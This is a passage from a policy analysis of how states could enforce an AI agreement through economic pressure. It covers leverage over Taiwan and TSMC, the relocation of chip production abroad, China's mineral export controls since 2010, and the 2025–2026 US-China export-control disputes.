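An AI agreement might not bind Taiwan directly. China claims the island and would probably object if Taiwan tried to sign as a state, and the United States ended official relations with Taiwan in 1979. More likely, the United States would take responsibility for TSMC's exports, or Taiwan would write the agreement's rules into its own law. Suppose Taiwan passed such a law, and its government then ignored a shipment of 100,000 undeclared processors.

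Other countries could put pressure on Taiwan without refusing its chips, because it depends on imported energy, Dutch machines, American design software and American weapons. But several of these measures would also reduce chip production. Chip factories use a great deal of electricity, so a fuel embargo would soon have much the same effect as refusing the chips. Wei already doubts that Taiwan's power supply can keep up with TSMC's expansion, according to ANI's *TSMC Advances Arizona Fab 2 Mass Production to Second Half of 2027* (2026).

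Withholding new ASML machines would be milder, since the existing factories could keep running. But the sanctioning countries would lose future growth in chip supply. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC's largest American customers are pressing it for more capacity. Withholding design software from TSMC would also disrupt American companies, because they need TSMC's engineers to prepare their designs for production.

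Withholding weapons and imposing tariffs are easier ways to put pressure on Taiwan because they need not affect its chip factories. Strategic Analysis Australia's *What a Taiwan war would mean* describes a proposed $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said was up to President Trump. Trump could delay the sale without reducing the supply of chips to American AI companies. But a long delay would leave Taiwan weaker against China, the country most likely to cut off Taiwan's chip exports altogether.

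Bloomberg Economics expects that China might begin a blockade by declaring the waters around Taiwan subject to Chinese customs inspections. If a coalition included China, an AI agreement that let members inspect chip shipments could give Beijing a more respectable reason for those inspections. Taiwan and the United States would probably refuse any agreement that allowed this.

### Penalties on TSMC

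Penalizing TSMC itself would avoid some of these problems. In late 2024, chips that TSMC had apparently made for Sophgo, a Chinese company, turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, another Chinese company. The US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced chips to China and investigated what had happened. Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to *Taiwan puts companies behind China’s AI ambitions on export control list* (Liu, 2025).

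A $1 billion fine would not deter TSMC by itself, since the company made about $23.7 billion in profit in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion every four days. The 2018 order that shut down ZTE by cutting it off from American technology was far more severe, but American AI companies did not need ZTE. A similar order against TSMC would stop production of Nvidia's processors.

Some penalties fall in between, such as restricting TSMC's factory in Nanjing, China, which makes older chips. Since the end of 2025, the factory has needed American approval each year to bring in restricted American equipment, according to a Tom's Hardware report republished by SoylentNews. If Washington withheld that approval, TSMC would lose money but could still make AI processors in Taiwan. This would cost American companies little, but it might not hurt TSMC enough to make it give up a large undeclared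 order.

Washington can also tell TSMC which customers it may serve. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also requires chipmakers to presume that advanced processors for certain customers need an American license. Before the rule, TSMC could check a Chinese company's design and conclude that it was not powerful enough to need a license.

TSMC responded within days by telling its staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer got a license, according to Reuters sources quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Most of the affected Chinese designers can now use only TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The company confirmed that it would comply with the rule but declined to comment on the details.

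An AI agreement could use the same kind of rule to stop an undeclared supply of chips at the factory. The rule would work even without punishing anyone, because the customer would receive no more chips. It can also affect innocent customers. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) says TSMC reportedly also held back shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance.

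### Private pressure and Taiwan's own export controls

The United States can also press Taiwan privately, as it did over the island's nuclear weapons program during the Cold War. Taiwan's recent export controls suggest that such pressure still works. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to the list of foreign companies that its exporters need a permit to supply. Experts told Liu that the step was largely symbolic because American rules already covered both companies. One of them, Min-yen Chiang, said that Washington had long wanted Taiwan to control sensitive exports on its own initiative.

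Sending restricted AI chips to China was still not a crime in Taiwan when prosecutors brought the island's first case of this kind. They accused three people of diverting about 50 Nvidia-powered servers, so they had to rely on charges such as document forgery, as Jacobs explains in *Taiwan is cracking down on AI chip smuggling*.

The government announced a much stricter policy in October 2026. Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin said that Taiwan would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. He gave no date for the new controls. He explained that Taiwan had made "quite some commitments" in its trade agreement with the United States. In that agreement, the United States cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent in return for investment and other commitments. Smugglers will face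 up to five years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

This record fits Drezner's claim that friendly states concede more readily than rivals do. But it is ambiguous evidence, because Taiwan has its own reasons to keep AI chips away from China and received lower tariffs in return. A demand to reveal a profitable customer in a friendly country would be a harder test of the claim.

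| Kind of pressure | Cost to the senders | Likely effect on Taiwan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip boycott or fuel embargo | Most of their new AI processors | Severe | Taiwan can expect them to back down |
| Fine on TSMC | Almost none | A few days' profit for the company | Too small to deter |
| American limits on TSMC's customers | Moderate, mostly from delays | Stops a particular supply | Only Washington can impose them quickly |
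| Private pressure over arms and tariffs | Low at first | Probably the strongest | Works only if Washington wants enforcement |

The last row matters most when the undeclared chips go to an American company. Washington might then prefer to say nothing, and no other country has similar influence over Taiwan. The Netherlands could delay ASML's machines, but it would be confronting both TSMC and the American government. Other members of the agreement would also find it hard to tell whether Washington had applied any pressure. Private pressure is therefore a credible way for the United States to enforce rules it supports, but it offers little assurance to China or anyone else who fears American cheating.

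### How far production has moved abroad

A boycott would be more credible if TSMC's customers could get enough processors from factories outside Taiwan. TSMC has been building such factories since 2020, when it chose Arizona as a site, but only one makes advanced processors so far.

| Factory | Process | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4 nm | Producing and contributing to profits |
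| Arizona, second | 3 nm | Building complete, volume production planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | More advanced | First equipment due in September 2027 |
| Arizona, fourth | More advanced | Site preparation |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first | Older specialty chips | Producing since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second | 3 nm | Volume production planned for 2028 |
| Dresden, Germany | Older specialty chips | Under construction |

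*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Observer and Chen, 2026) gives the Arizona dates. Focus Taiwan reported the plan for the second Kumamoto factory. TrendForce describes the Dresden factory and the first Kumamoto factory as specialty plants, so neither would help an AI developer much.

TSMC is expanding in the United States, but it is expanding faster in Taiwan. In July 2026 it raised its planned American investment to $265 billion and its planned chipmaking and packaging facilities there to 12, according to Verdict's *TSMC adds $100bn to US Arizona plan* (2026). It has also sent teams to look at sites in Texas. But of the nearly 20 facilities it has in development, Observer counts 13 in Taiwan and five or six overseas. Its newest process in volume production, at 2 nanometers, is running in Taiwan, where capacity should more than double in 2027.

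Taiwan's government also limits what TSMC can make abroad. Under its N-1 rule, overseas factories have to stay at least one generation behind the most advanced process in Taiwan. In late 2025 the government was considering a stricter two-generation rule, N-2, according to Telepolis' *Tajwan rozważa ograniczenia*. That could keep overseas factories two to four years behind, depending on how officials count generations.

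The stricter rule could conflict with the plan to make 3-nanometer chips in Arizona in 2027, since TSMC is already making 2-nanometer chips in Taiwan. The conflict might end in 2028, when TSMC expects to start volume production of a 1.4-nanometer process, which would put 3 nanometers at least two generations behind. Taiwan has a good reason to keep some gap between its chips and Arizona's, because it loses part of the silicon shield if American customers can buy the same chips from Arizona.

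### How much production abroad would be enough

The price formula that Bolhuis and colleagues use gives a rough idea of how much production would have to move before a boycott became credible. The table applies it with the trade elasticities that Baqaee and colleagues chose, 0.5 for the first few months and 1.5 for one year, when buyers can switch suppliers more easily.

| Share of AI processors made in Taiwan | Price in the first months of a boycott | Price after a year |
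|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 times the old price | 4.6 times |
| 62% | 6.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |

If AI companies could bear a price rise of about 60 percent, a sudden boycott would be credible only once about 80 percent of AI processors came from outside Taiwan. About 50 percent might be enough if the sanctioning countries had a year's stock of chips or announced the boycott a year ahead. These thresholds are only illustrative, because both elasticities describe trade in general and moving a processor to another company's factory can require redesigning it. Switching to TSMC's own overseas factories would be easier because they use the same processes.

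One 4-nanometer factory in Arizona is far from enough to meet either threshold. The factories due in 2027 and 2028 will help, but TSMC is adding more than twice as many facilities in Taiwan as abroad. Reaching the 50 percent threshold before the 2030s therefore looks unlikely, unless Samsung or Intel wins a much larger share of AI orders.

Packaging could delay it further. In October 2026 TSMC was still evaluating advanced packaging capacity in the United States, according to NOWnews. If factories outside Taiwan could make half of the world's AI processors but package only a fifth of the world's supply, a boycott would leave buyers with that fifth.

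The overseas factories would also have to keep running during a dispute with Taiwan. They belong to TSMC, and Wei insists that TSMC would have to operate any factory it develops with Elon Musk's Terafab chip project. Most of TSMC's researchers work in Taiwan, where the government closely supervises chip industry staff, as Telepolis reports. If Taiwan ordered those researchers to stop helping, the Arizona factories might keep making their current chips for some time but would struggle to introduce the next generation.

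## China's mineral export restrictions from 2010 to 2024

Moving chip production out of Taiwan would leave data centers just as dependent on metals that Chinese companies refine. China has restricted exports of such metals several times since 2010, at first without admitting it and later under a published law. These cases are the closest evidence of how China might use minerals in a dispute over an AI agreement, whether to punish an American violation or to retaliate against American sanctions.

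### Refineries, ore and data centers

*Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) puts China's share of the world's known rare earth reserves at only about 30 percent. Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* cites an International Energy Agency figure of about 61 percent for China's share of mining. China's share of refining is much higher because other countries send it their ore. *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* (Wang, Cook and Teixeira) notes that Myanmar mines a large but unknown share of the world's rare earths and ships all of it to China. A new mine outside China therefore does little to reduce a buyer's dependence on China unless someone also builds a refinery elsewhere.

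Rare earth refining is hard to relocate because the elements are so alike chemically that separating them takes many rounds of treatment with solvents, which leave a lot of toxic waste. The United States led the industry in the 1980s, largely through the Mountain Pass mine in California, which stopped production in 2002. Vekasi attributes China's rise to lower costs, weak environmental regulation and state investment. Gholz and Hughes (2021) add that China's largest rare earth mine also produces iron ore, which helps pay its fixed costs and gives it an advantage over competitors that sell only rare earths.

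| Material | Main uses in or around a data center |
|---|---|
| Gallium | Power electronics, radio-frequency chips |
| Germanium | Optical fiber, some fast communication chips |
| Antimony | Flame retardants, some specialized semiconductors |
| Rare earths | Magnets in the motors of cooling fans, pumps and hard drives |
| Graphite | Backup batteries |

Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* describes the uses of the first three materials. An AI processor is mostly silicon, so a shortage of these materials would probably affect the equipment around it first. Fans and cables already in place would keep working, so a mineral embargo, like a chip embargo, would mainly slow the construction of new data centers.

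### The 2010 dispute with Japan

On the morning of September 7, 2010, a Japanese coast guard vessel found a Chinese trawler about 12 kilometers from the uninhabited Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. *'Power Shift' in East Asia?* (Hagström, 2012) reports that the trawler collided with the vessel, refused to stop for inspection, and collided with a second one during the chase. Japan arrested the captain, Zhan Qixiong, and took his 14 crew members ashore. It soon sent the crew home but kept Zhan. By September 19 the Chinese government had summoned the Japanese ambassador six times, once at two in the morning.

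That day Japan extended Zhan's detention. China canceled official exchanges, discouraged tourism to Japan and detained four Japanese citizens, allegedly for photographing military sites. Japanese companies reported that their rare earth shipments from China stopped on September 21. At about the same time, Premier Wen Jiabao was in New York demanding Zhan's release.

Japan released Zhan without charges on September 25. Chinese customs offices began clearing some shipments a few days later, but Wang and colleagues describe delays that lasted until mid-November and also affected some cargo for the United States and Europe. Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy* (2010) reported that the ban ended as it had begun, "quietly and without official notification." China never admitted to a ban, and on October 8 Wen said it had not obstructed the rare earth trade and would not do so.

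### Whether China ordered an embargo

In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston doubted the story, concluding from Japan's customs records that any embargo was "a very ragged one." He looked at six categories of rare earths arriving at four ports, which gave him 24 import figures a month. He found no relationship between ports in about two-thirds of his comparisons, although an order from Beijing should have reduced all 24 figures together. Imports rose from August to September in 46 percent of the cases, and from September to October in 17 percent.

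The September figure is weak evidence, because a halt that began on September 21 could affect only the last few days of that month's arrivals. The October figure is a fairer test, but it supports Johnston less than he suggests, because if imports rose in 17 percent of cases, they fell or stayed level in the other 83 percent.

Export quotas might also explain the October fall. In July 2010 China had cut its rare earth export quotas, leaving the limit for the whole year about 40 percent lower than in 2009. The French research institute Ifri pointed out that exporters were quickly reaching this limit of just over 30,000 tons, so exports to Japan might have fallen anyway. Estimates quoted by Erickson (2019) support part of this argument. Exporters used 66 percent of their quota in 2008 and 53 percent in 2009, but the 2010 cuts raised the rate to 93 percent. However, Wang and colleagues cite traders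 who did not expect anyone to run out before late October, and who said that even producers with quota left had been discouraged from exporting.

The best evidence for an order to halt shipments comes from the companies. Japan's economy ministry surveyed 152 firms, and all 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported difficulties. Vekasi reports that 45 percent had goods stopped in the customs area at the port, 35 percent had customs refuse their exports, and 25 percent faced new paperwork they could not complete. These firms had an interest in getting their government's help, but if their reports were false, they would have had to invent very similar stories. China's commerce minister, Chen Deming, suggested on September 26 that exporters might be pausing shipments out of patriotism, which is hard to reconcile with there being no halt.

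Gholz and Hughes also suggest a reason for the uneven customs data. Japan buys so little rare earth material that one small ship carrying some smuggled material could meet much of its normal demand. Japanese officials told them that China's central government had given an order, though customs offices carried it out differently. A deliberate but poorly enforced halt seems more likely than a coincidence, but nobody outside the Chinese government has shown who ordered it.

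### Whether the halt freed the captain

Japan released Zhan four days after the halt reportedly began and two days after the first press reports of it. That was probably too soon for factories to run short, so any pressure must have come from fear of a longer halt. On September 24, a Japanese newspaper quoted the economy minister, Banri Kaieda, as warning that the problem could seriously impede growth.

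But China was applying other pressure at the same time, including the detention of the four Japanese citizens, and there is no way to separate the effects. Japan might also have released Zhan without any pressure. Chinese officials told Johnston that Japan had an unwritten practice of quickly releasing fishermen caught near the islands, and it had done the same with Chinese activists in 2004.

Vekasi calls the use of rare earths a failure because China gained nothing on the question of who owns the islands. Japan even nationalized some of them in 2012. Wang and colleagues think China had the narrower aim of freeing the captain, in which case it succeeded. The difference matters for an AI agreement, where letting inspectors into one building would be closer in size to releasing the captain, while giving up a program that might produce a decisive military lead would be closer to giving up the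 islands.

Critics in Japan accused Prime Minister Naoto Kan of giving in to China by making even this small concession, although China denied that it had imposed any embargo. China's denial therefore did not protect Kan from the political damage of appearing to yield, and such damage is central to Drezner's explanation of why rivals hold out. The episode also led Japan to look for other suppliers, but China still provided 63 percent of its rare earth metal imports in 2024, according to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*.

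### The WTO case and the end of the quotas

Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China's rare-earth policy* (2010) reported that Japan could hardly challenge the undeclared halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO) when China neither acknowledged nor documented it. The quotas were easier to challenge because China published them, and they affected every foreign buyer. They also did more lasting damage to the market. Human Progress reports that cerium, one of the cheaper rare earths, rose from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 in July 2011, about 36 times the earlier price.

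The United States opened a WTO case in March 2012, and the European Union and Japan brought parallel cases. China argued that its quotas conserved a limited resource and that its export duties protected the environment. A WTO panel rejected both defenses in March 2014. The Appellate Body upheld all the panel's significant findings that August, and the parties gave China until May 2, 2015, to comply, according to USTR's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*. China dropped the quotas at the start of 2015, about four and a half years after it cut them deeply in July 2010.

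China obeyed an adverse ruling without anyone having to impose sanctions, which is encouraging for an AI agreement with an independent tribunal. But by then China had little left to protect. In *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly*, Beattie (2015) argues that the market did at least as much as the WTO to defeat the quotas, and that Chinese companies helped by evading their own government's limits. China would have much more reason to defy a ruling that it had to close a valuable AI project.

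### From quotas to export licenses

China later built an export control system that is easier to defend at the WTO. Its Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, lets the government require licenses for exports or ban them on national security grounds. The law also permits reciprocal measures against countries that abuse their own export controls. WTO rules contain an exception for essential security interests, so a government that cites security has a better defense than one that claims to be conserving ore. The United States relies on the same exception for its chip controls and would find it awkward to object to China's use of it.

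China first made important use of export restrictions against the chip industry in 2023, when it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium on August 1. The requirement applied to every destination, though most observers saw it as a response to chip controls by the United States and its allies. Chinese customs data showed no exports of either metal that month, while companies waited for approval. Tom's Hardware reports that gallium prices rose sharply and buyers scrambled to find suppliers outside China. Exports later resumed as officials granted licenses.

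Washington tightened its chip export controls in October 2023, and within days China announced that exporters of high-grade graphite would need licenses too. The graphite requirement mainly threatened makers of electric car batteries, so it put little direct pressure on AI companies. In 2024 China added antimony to the list of minerals that require export licenses.

China then targeted the United States specifically. On December 2, 2024, the Biden administration expanded its restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day with Announcement No. 46. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it banned exports of all dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. Officials would also, in principle, not license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United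 States, and would check more strictly who would use Chinese graphite there and for what.

| Restriction | Apparent trigger | Legal form | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt in shipments to Japan, September 2010 | Arrest of the captain | None acknowledged | Released him, kept the islands |
| Rare earth quota cut, July 2010 | Industrial policy | Published quota | Sued at the WTO and won |
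| Gallium and germanium, August 2023 | Chip controls by the United States and its allies | License for all destinations | Tightened chip controls |
| Graphite, December 2023 | New American chip controls | License for all destinations | Expanded chip controls again in 2024 |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony, December 2024 | Those expanded controls | Refusal of licenses for the United States | Kept the controls and sought other suppliers |

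The table gives little reason to think that mineral restrictions alone can reverse a major American policy. They may have discouraged Washington from adopting even stricter chip controls, but such restraint would be hard to detect. China may also have had a more modest aim, such as showing its own public and other governments that it would retaliate against American controls. China suspended the December 2024 ban a year later, after both countries had imposed much broader restrictions and then agreed to a truce.

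A ban aimed at one country is also easy to get around. In a note accompanying the article by Wang and colleagues, the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that American companies can buy the metals through third countries as long as China keeps selling to those countries, much as Huawei has done with restricted chips. To stop this, China would have to track its metals after export or sell less to everyone.

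### How licensing works as pressure

Under a license system, officials decide whether to approve each shipment after the exporter applies and names the buyer and intended use. To apply pressure, Chinese officials can ask for another document or take longer to reply without announcing a new rule, then speed up again once the dispute is over. Defense One (2025) describes the message to foreign governments as steady access for those that align with China's interests and delays or paperwork problems for those that challenge them. Some Japanese importers experienced this in 2010, when officials suddenly asked for documents the importers could not supply.

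Officials can also choose which users to hurt. Suppose China accused an American laboratory of a secret training run. It could keep approving gallium exports to companies that make phone chargers while delaying them for a company that makes power equipment for data centers. China would lose only a few sales and could increase the pressure one export application at a time. This would be closer to what the limited-measures view recommends than to a general embargo.

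Total export figures may not show whether China favors some buyers over others. Evenett (2026) found in *Divide and Rule?* that in the six months after the truce of late 2025, China exported more rare earth magnets than in the same months of any of the previous four years, but distributed them unevenly among its main trading partners. The uneven distribution doesn't prove coercion, since demand also differs between countries. But a country could be short of magnets even while China truthfully reported record total exports.

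Export license applications show Beijing which foreign companies need a material, how much they buy and what they make with it. Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect applies here as well as their chokepoint effect, because a government that reads thousands of applications learns where a shortage would do the most harm.

Deniability makes export licensing harder to use for enforcing an agreement, because a penalty can change a state's conduct only if that state knows what it is for and how to end it. An American company waiting for gallium might not know whether the delay was a sanction or slow processing, and the US government might not know either. If China denied imposing a penalty, other members of the agreement couldn't judge whether it was proportionate to the violation. To use licensing as an open sanction, China would have to state its demand and the date on which normal approvals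 would resume, and so give up the deniability that provides much of the system's convenience.

According to VOA, in November 2026 China extended its suspension of the December 2024 ban, but only until January 27, 2027. The general license requirements and the ban on sales to American military users remain in force. If the Commerce Ministry does nothing before that date, its officials will again have to refuse the licenses.

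## The exchange of export controls between the United States and China in 2025 and 2026

China suspended its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States as part of a trade truce. The truce followed about seven months in which each country had cut off the other's supply of goods that were hard to replace. This dispute is the closest thing to a test of what happens when two states at the center of AI supply chains penalize each other. But it was over trade and technology, and neither government was enforcing an AI agreement or accusing the other of breaking one.

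### Tariffs, magnets and design software

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every American trading partner. Only China retaliated with full force, according to The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip*, and some duties eventually reached 145 percent. That month, China also began requiring licenses to export seven of the seventeen rare earths, and magnets made from them, to any country. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets working at high temperatures.

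The magnet shortage stopped factories within weeks. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for about a week in May, and Suzuki suspended production of a small car in Japan. Like Boeing's wire connectors, the magnets were worth very little compared with the products they went into.

The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to cut their tariffs for 90 days. US officials expected China to resume magnet exports, and when Chinese officials were slow to approve licenses, the United States added export controls of its own. Late that month the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA to stop selling chip design software to China. It also restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics, and of engine parts for China's new airliner.

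Design software is one of the tightest chokepoints in the supply chain, but the US ban on selling it to China lasted only about five weeks. At talks in London in June, China promised to approve magnet exports to civilian buyers faster, and in early July the United States allowed the software sales again. In August the two governments extended their tariff truce to November.

Each side had used its control over one supply to regain access to another. The settlement still slightly favored China, because the United States dropped its ban while China kept its license requirement and could slow approvals again at any time.

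### The affiliates rule and China's October controls

The summer truce broke down over a change to the Entity List. A listed Chinese company could often keep buying American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. On September 29, 2025, BIS closed this route by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. By most estimates, the change covered thousands of additional companies.

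China responded on October 9 with much broader controls. Any company outside China would need the Chinese commerce ministry's permission to export goods containing more than 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths, or goods made with Chinese rare earth technology, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) explains that the threshold was a share of the product's value. A Thai factory selling a $40 cooling fan would have needed a Chinese license if the rare earths in it were worth more than four cents.

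This was an extraterritorial sanction, meaning that it applied to the conduct of foreign firms outside China. The United States had claimed similar authority over foreign chips made with American tools. China's rules also provided for a separate review of rare earths meant for advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses, so they affected the AI industry much more directly than the gallium and graphite rules had. Other parts of the package covered lithium batteries and industrial diamonds.

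Trump threatened to reply with a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a complete ban on exports of critical software, but neither took effect. On October 30 he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed to suspend the newest measures.

### What the Busan truce left in force

China suspended the October controls for a year and agreed to buy more American soybeans. It also suspended its December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until November 27, 2026, according to Newsmax's *China Suspends Ban on Exports of Gallium, Germanium, Antimony to US* (2025). The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year. It also lowered its average tariff on Chinese goods, from 57 to 47 percent according to Antena 3.

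Much of what the two sides gave up had done little or no damage yet. The 0.1 percent rule had not taken effect when China suspended it, and the affiliates rule was only a month old. China kept its April licensing requirement for seven rare earths, which had stopped car factories, and Trump kept his ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
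| American tariffs of April 2025 | Ruled illegal by the Supreme Court, with others in preparation |
| Chinese licensing of seven rare earths and magnets, April 2025 | In force |
| American ban on design software sales, May 2025 | Lifted in July 2025 |
| American affiliates rule, September 2025 | Suspended for a year from November 2025, presumably extended with the truce |
| Chinese controls of October 2025, including the 0.1 percent rule | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
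| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| American ban on Blackwell sales to China | In force |
| American rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | In force, with 90 days' grace for existing services |

Rare earth shipments recovered, though it is unclear how much of the recovery reached American buyers. Antena 3, citing the news agency EFE, reports that China's rare earth exports rose 75 percent from September to October 2025 after three months of decline. The truce can't explain that rise, because the Busan meeting took place on October 30. Evenett found high magnet exports over the following six months, which are better evidence of a lasting recovery, though China distributed the magnets unevenly. In November 2026, American officials were still complaining that magnets arrived more slowly and in smaller amounts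 than they had expected, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

### The reversals on H20 and H200 chips

While the two governments were bargaining over magnets, Washington repeatedly changed its policy on which processors China could buy. Nvidia had designed the H20 to be weak enough to export to China under earlier rules. In April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a license, which stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant the licenses, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the rare earth talks. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

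Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such exports with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to customers in the United States for use there, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government charged a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country.

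By then Beijing was the main obstacle to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in China. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong because Chinese authorities withheld permission to import them in bulk, according to the Reuters account in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them, but she did not give a reason.

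Chinese companies evidently want the H200, although Bessent remarked that few of them order it. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million of the chips in their data centers in Southeast Asia, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, and BIS returned the applications without a decision. The Chinese government would rather have companies buy from Huawei. Threatening to withhold H200s is therefore a weak penalty, because Beijing has already chosen to accept most of the harm that losing them would do.

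The reversals also damaged the credibility of American controls in general. The H20 restriction lasted about three months, and Washington lifted it in return for money and, if Lutnick is right, magnets. This adds to the concern, raised by the ZTE case, that a target could buy relief without ending its violation.

### Small penalties in 2026

For most of 2026, the truce depended on a tacit bargain, which The Business Times describes as no new American technology restrictions in return for a steady supply of minerals. Both sides tested the limits of this bargain. The US Federal Communications Commission restricted Chinese drones, routers, testing laboratories and, in July, advanced robots.

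On August 5 China replied with measures that matched some of these quite closely. It required case-by-case review of drone exports to the United States and suspended follow-up factory inspections by American certification agencies. It also barred six American organizations from doing business in China for supporting sanctions over Xinjiang. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson quoted in China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) called the measures "overall restrained" but warned of more if Washington added restrictions.

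The limited-measures view recommends this kind of exchange, and it did not endanger the truce. China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) reports that the two governments extended the truce in September by two months, to January 10. On November 9 China extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls to the same date, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). But the August measures brought no American concession, and a week after the November extension Washington took a much larger step.

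### The November 2026 chip rule

On November 16, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, BIS released its rule limiting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. BIS had already declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

The new rule could deprive China of a good deal of computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign data centers supply about a fifth of China's AI computing, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. That third equals about 1.2 million H100 chips. In the newsletter's model, every 10 percent of this rented computing that the rule stops puts China slightly more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. If the rule stopped half of it, the delay would be nearly six months, a serious penalty but far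 less severe than a shutdown like ZTE's.

How much computing the rule stops depends on how Commerce Department officials apply it. Data centers already serving Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19 to get a license, according to National Law Review, so most of the effect on existing services will come after February 17, 2027. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose a user's next video. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to ChinaTalk. If officials read the exemption broadly, much of that computing might continue.

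China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, although China's own 0.1 percent rule had similarly claimed authority over foreign factories. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that on November 17 the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States were to "insist on going its own way". The ministry named no measure or deadline, which made it easier to do nothing later without openly backing down.

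A week later, on November 24, China extended the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted by VOA, noted that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce. Beijing thus kept the ban available for the next round of bargaining.

Both governments then announced further measures. On November 25 Washington proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods and said the rate could double. The tariff is still a proposal and might take effect in February or March, according to Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* (2026). On November 30 China announced that exporters of certain walking robots, robot joints and related software would need licenses from December 29.

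China's robot export controls may be a delayed reply to American restrictions, but Beijing has not described them that way. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) attributes them to the robots' military uses and does not mention the chip rule. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, calls the move tit-for-tat and connects it to the American robot restrictions of July. China shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, but few factories use them yet, so a shortage would mostly inconvenience researchers. Chinese manufacturers might suffer more, and shares in Unitree, one of the largest, fell by as much as 9.2 percent.

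### Who yielded on what

The case that China forced an American retreat is strong for 2025. After magnets ran short, Washington restored software sales, allowed H20 sales again, suspended the affiliates rule and cut tariffs. China's earlier mineral restrictions had brought no comparable concessions, probably because a gallium shortage did not stop car factories within weeks. Fear of another shortage may also have protected Chinese companies in 2026. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

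But Washington kept its ban on the most advanced chips through every round, even though lifting it was what China wanted most. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, quoted in The Business Times, thinks export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except Taiwan. Some American concessions also had other causes. Huang lobbied for months to sell the H200, and the tariffs were expensive for American consumers regardless of what China did about magnets.

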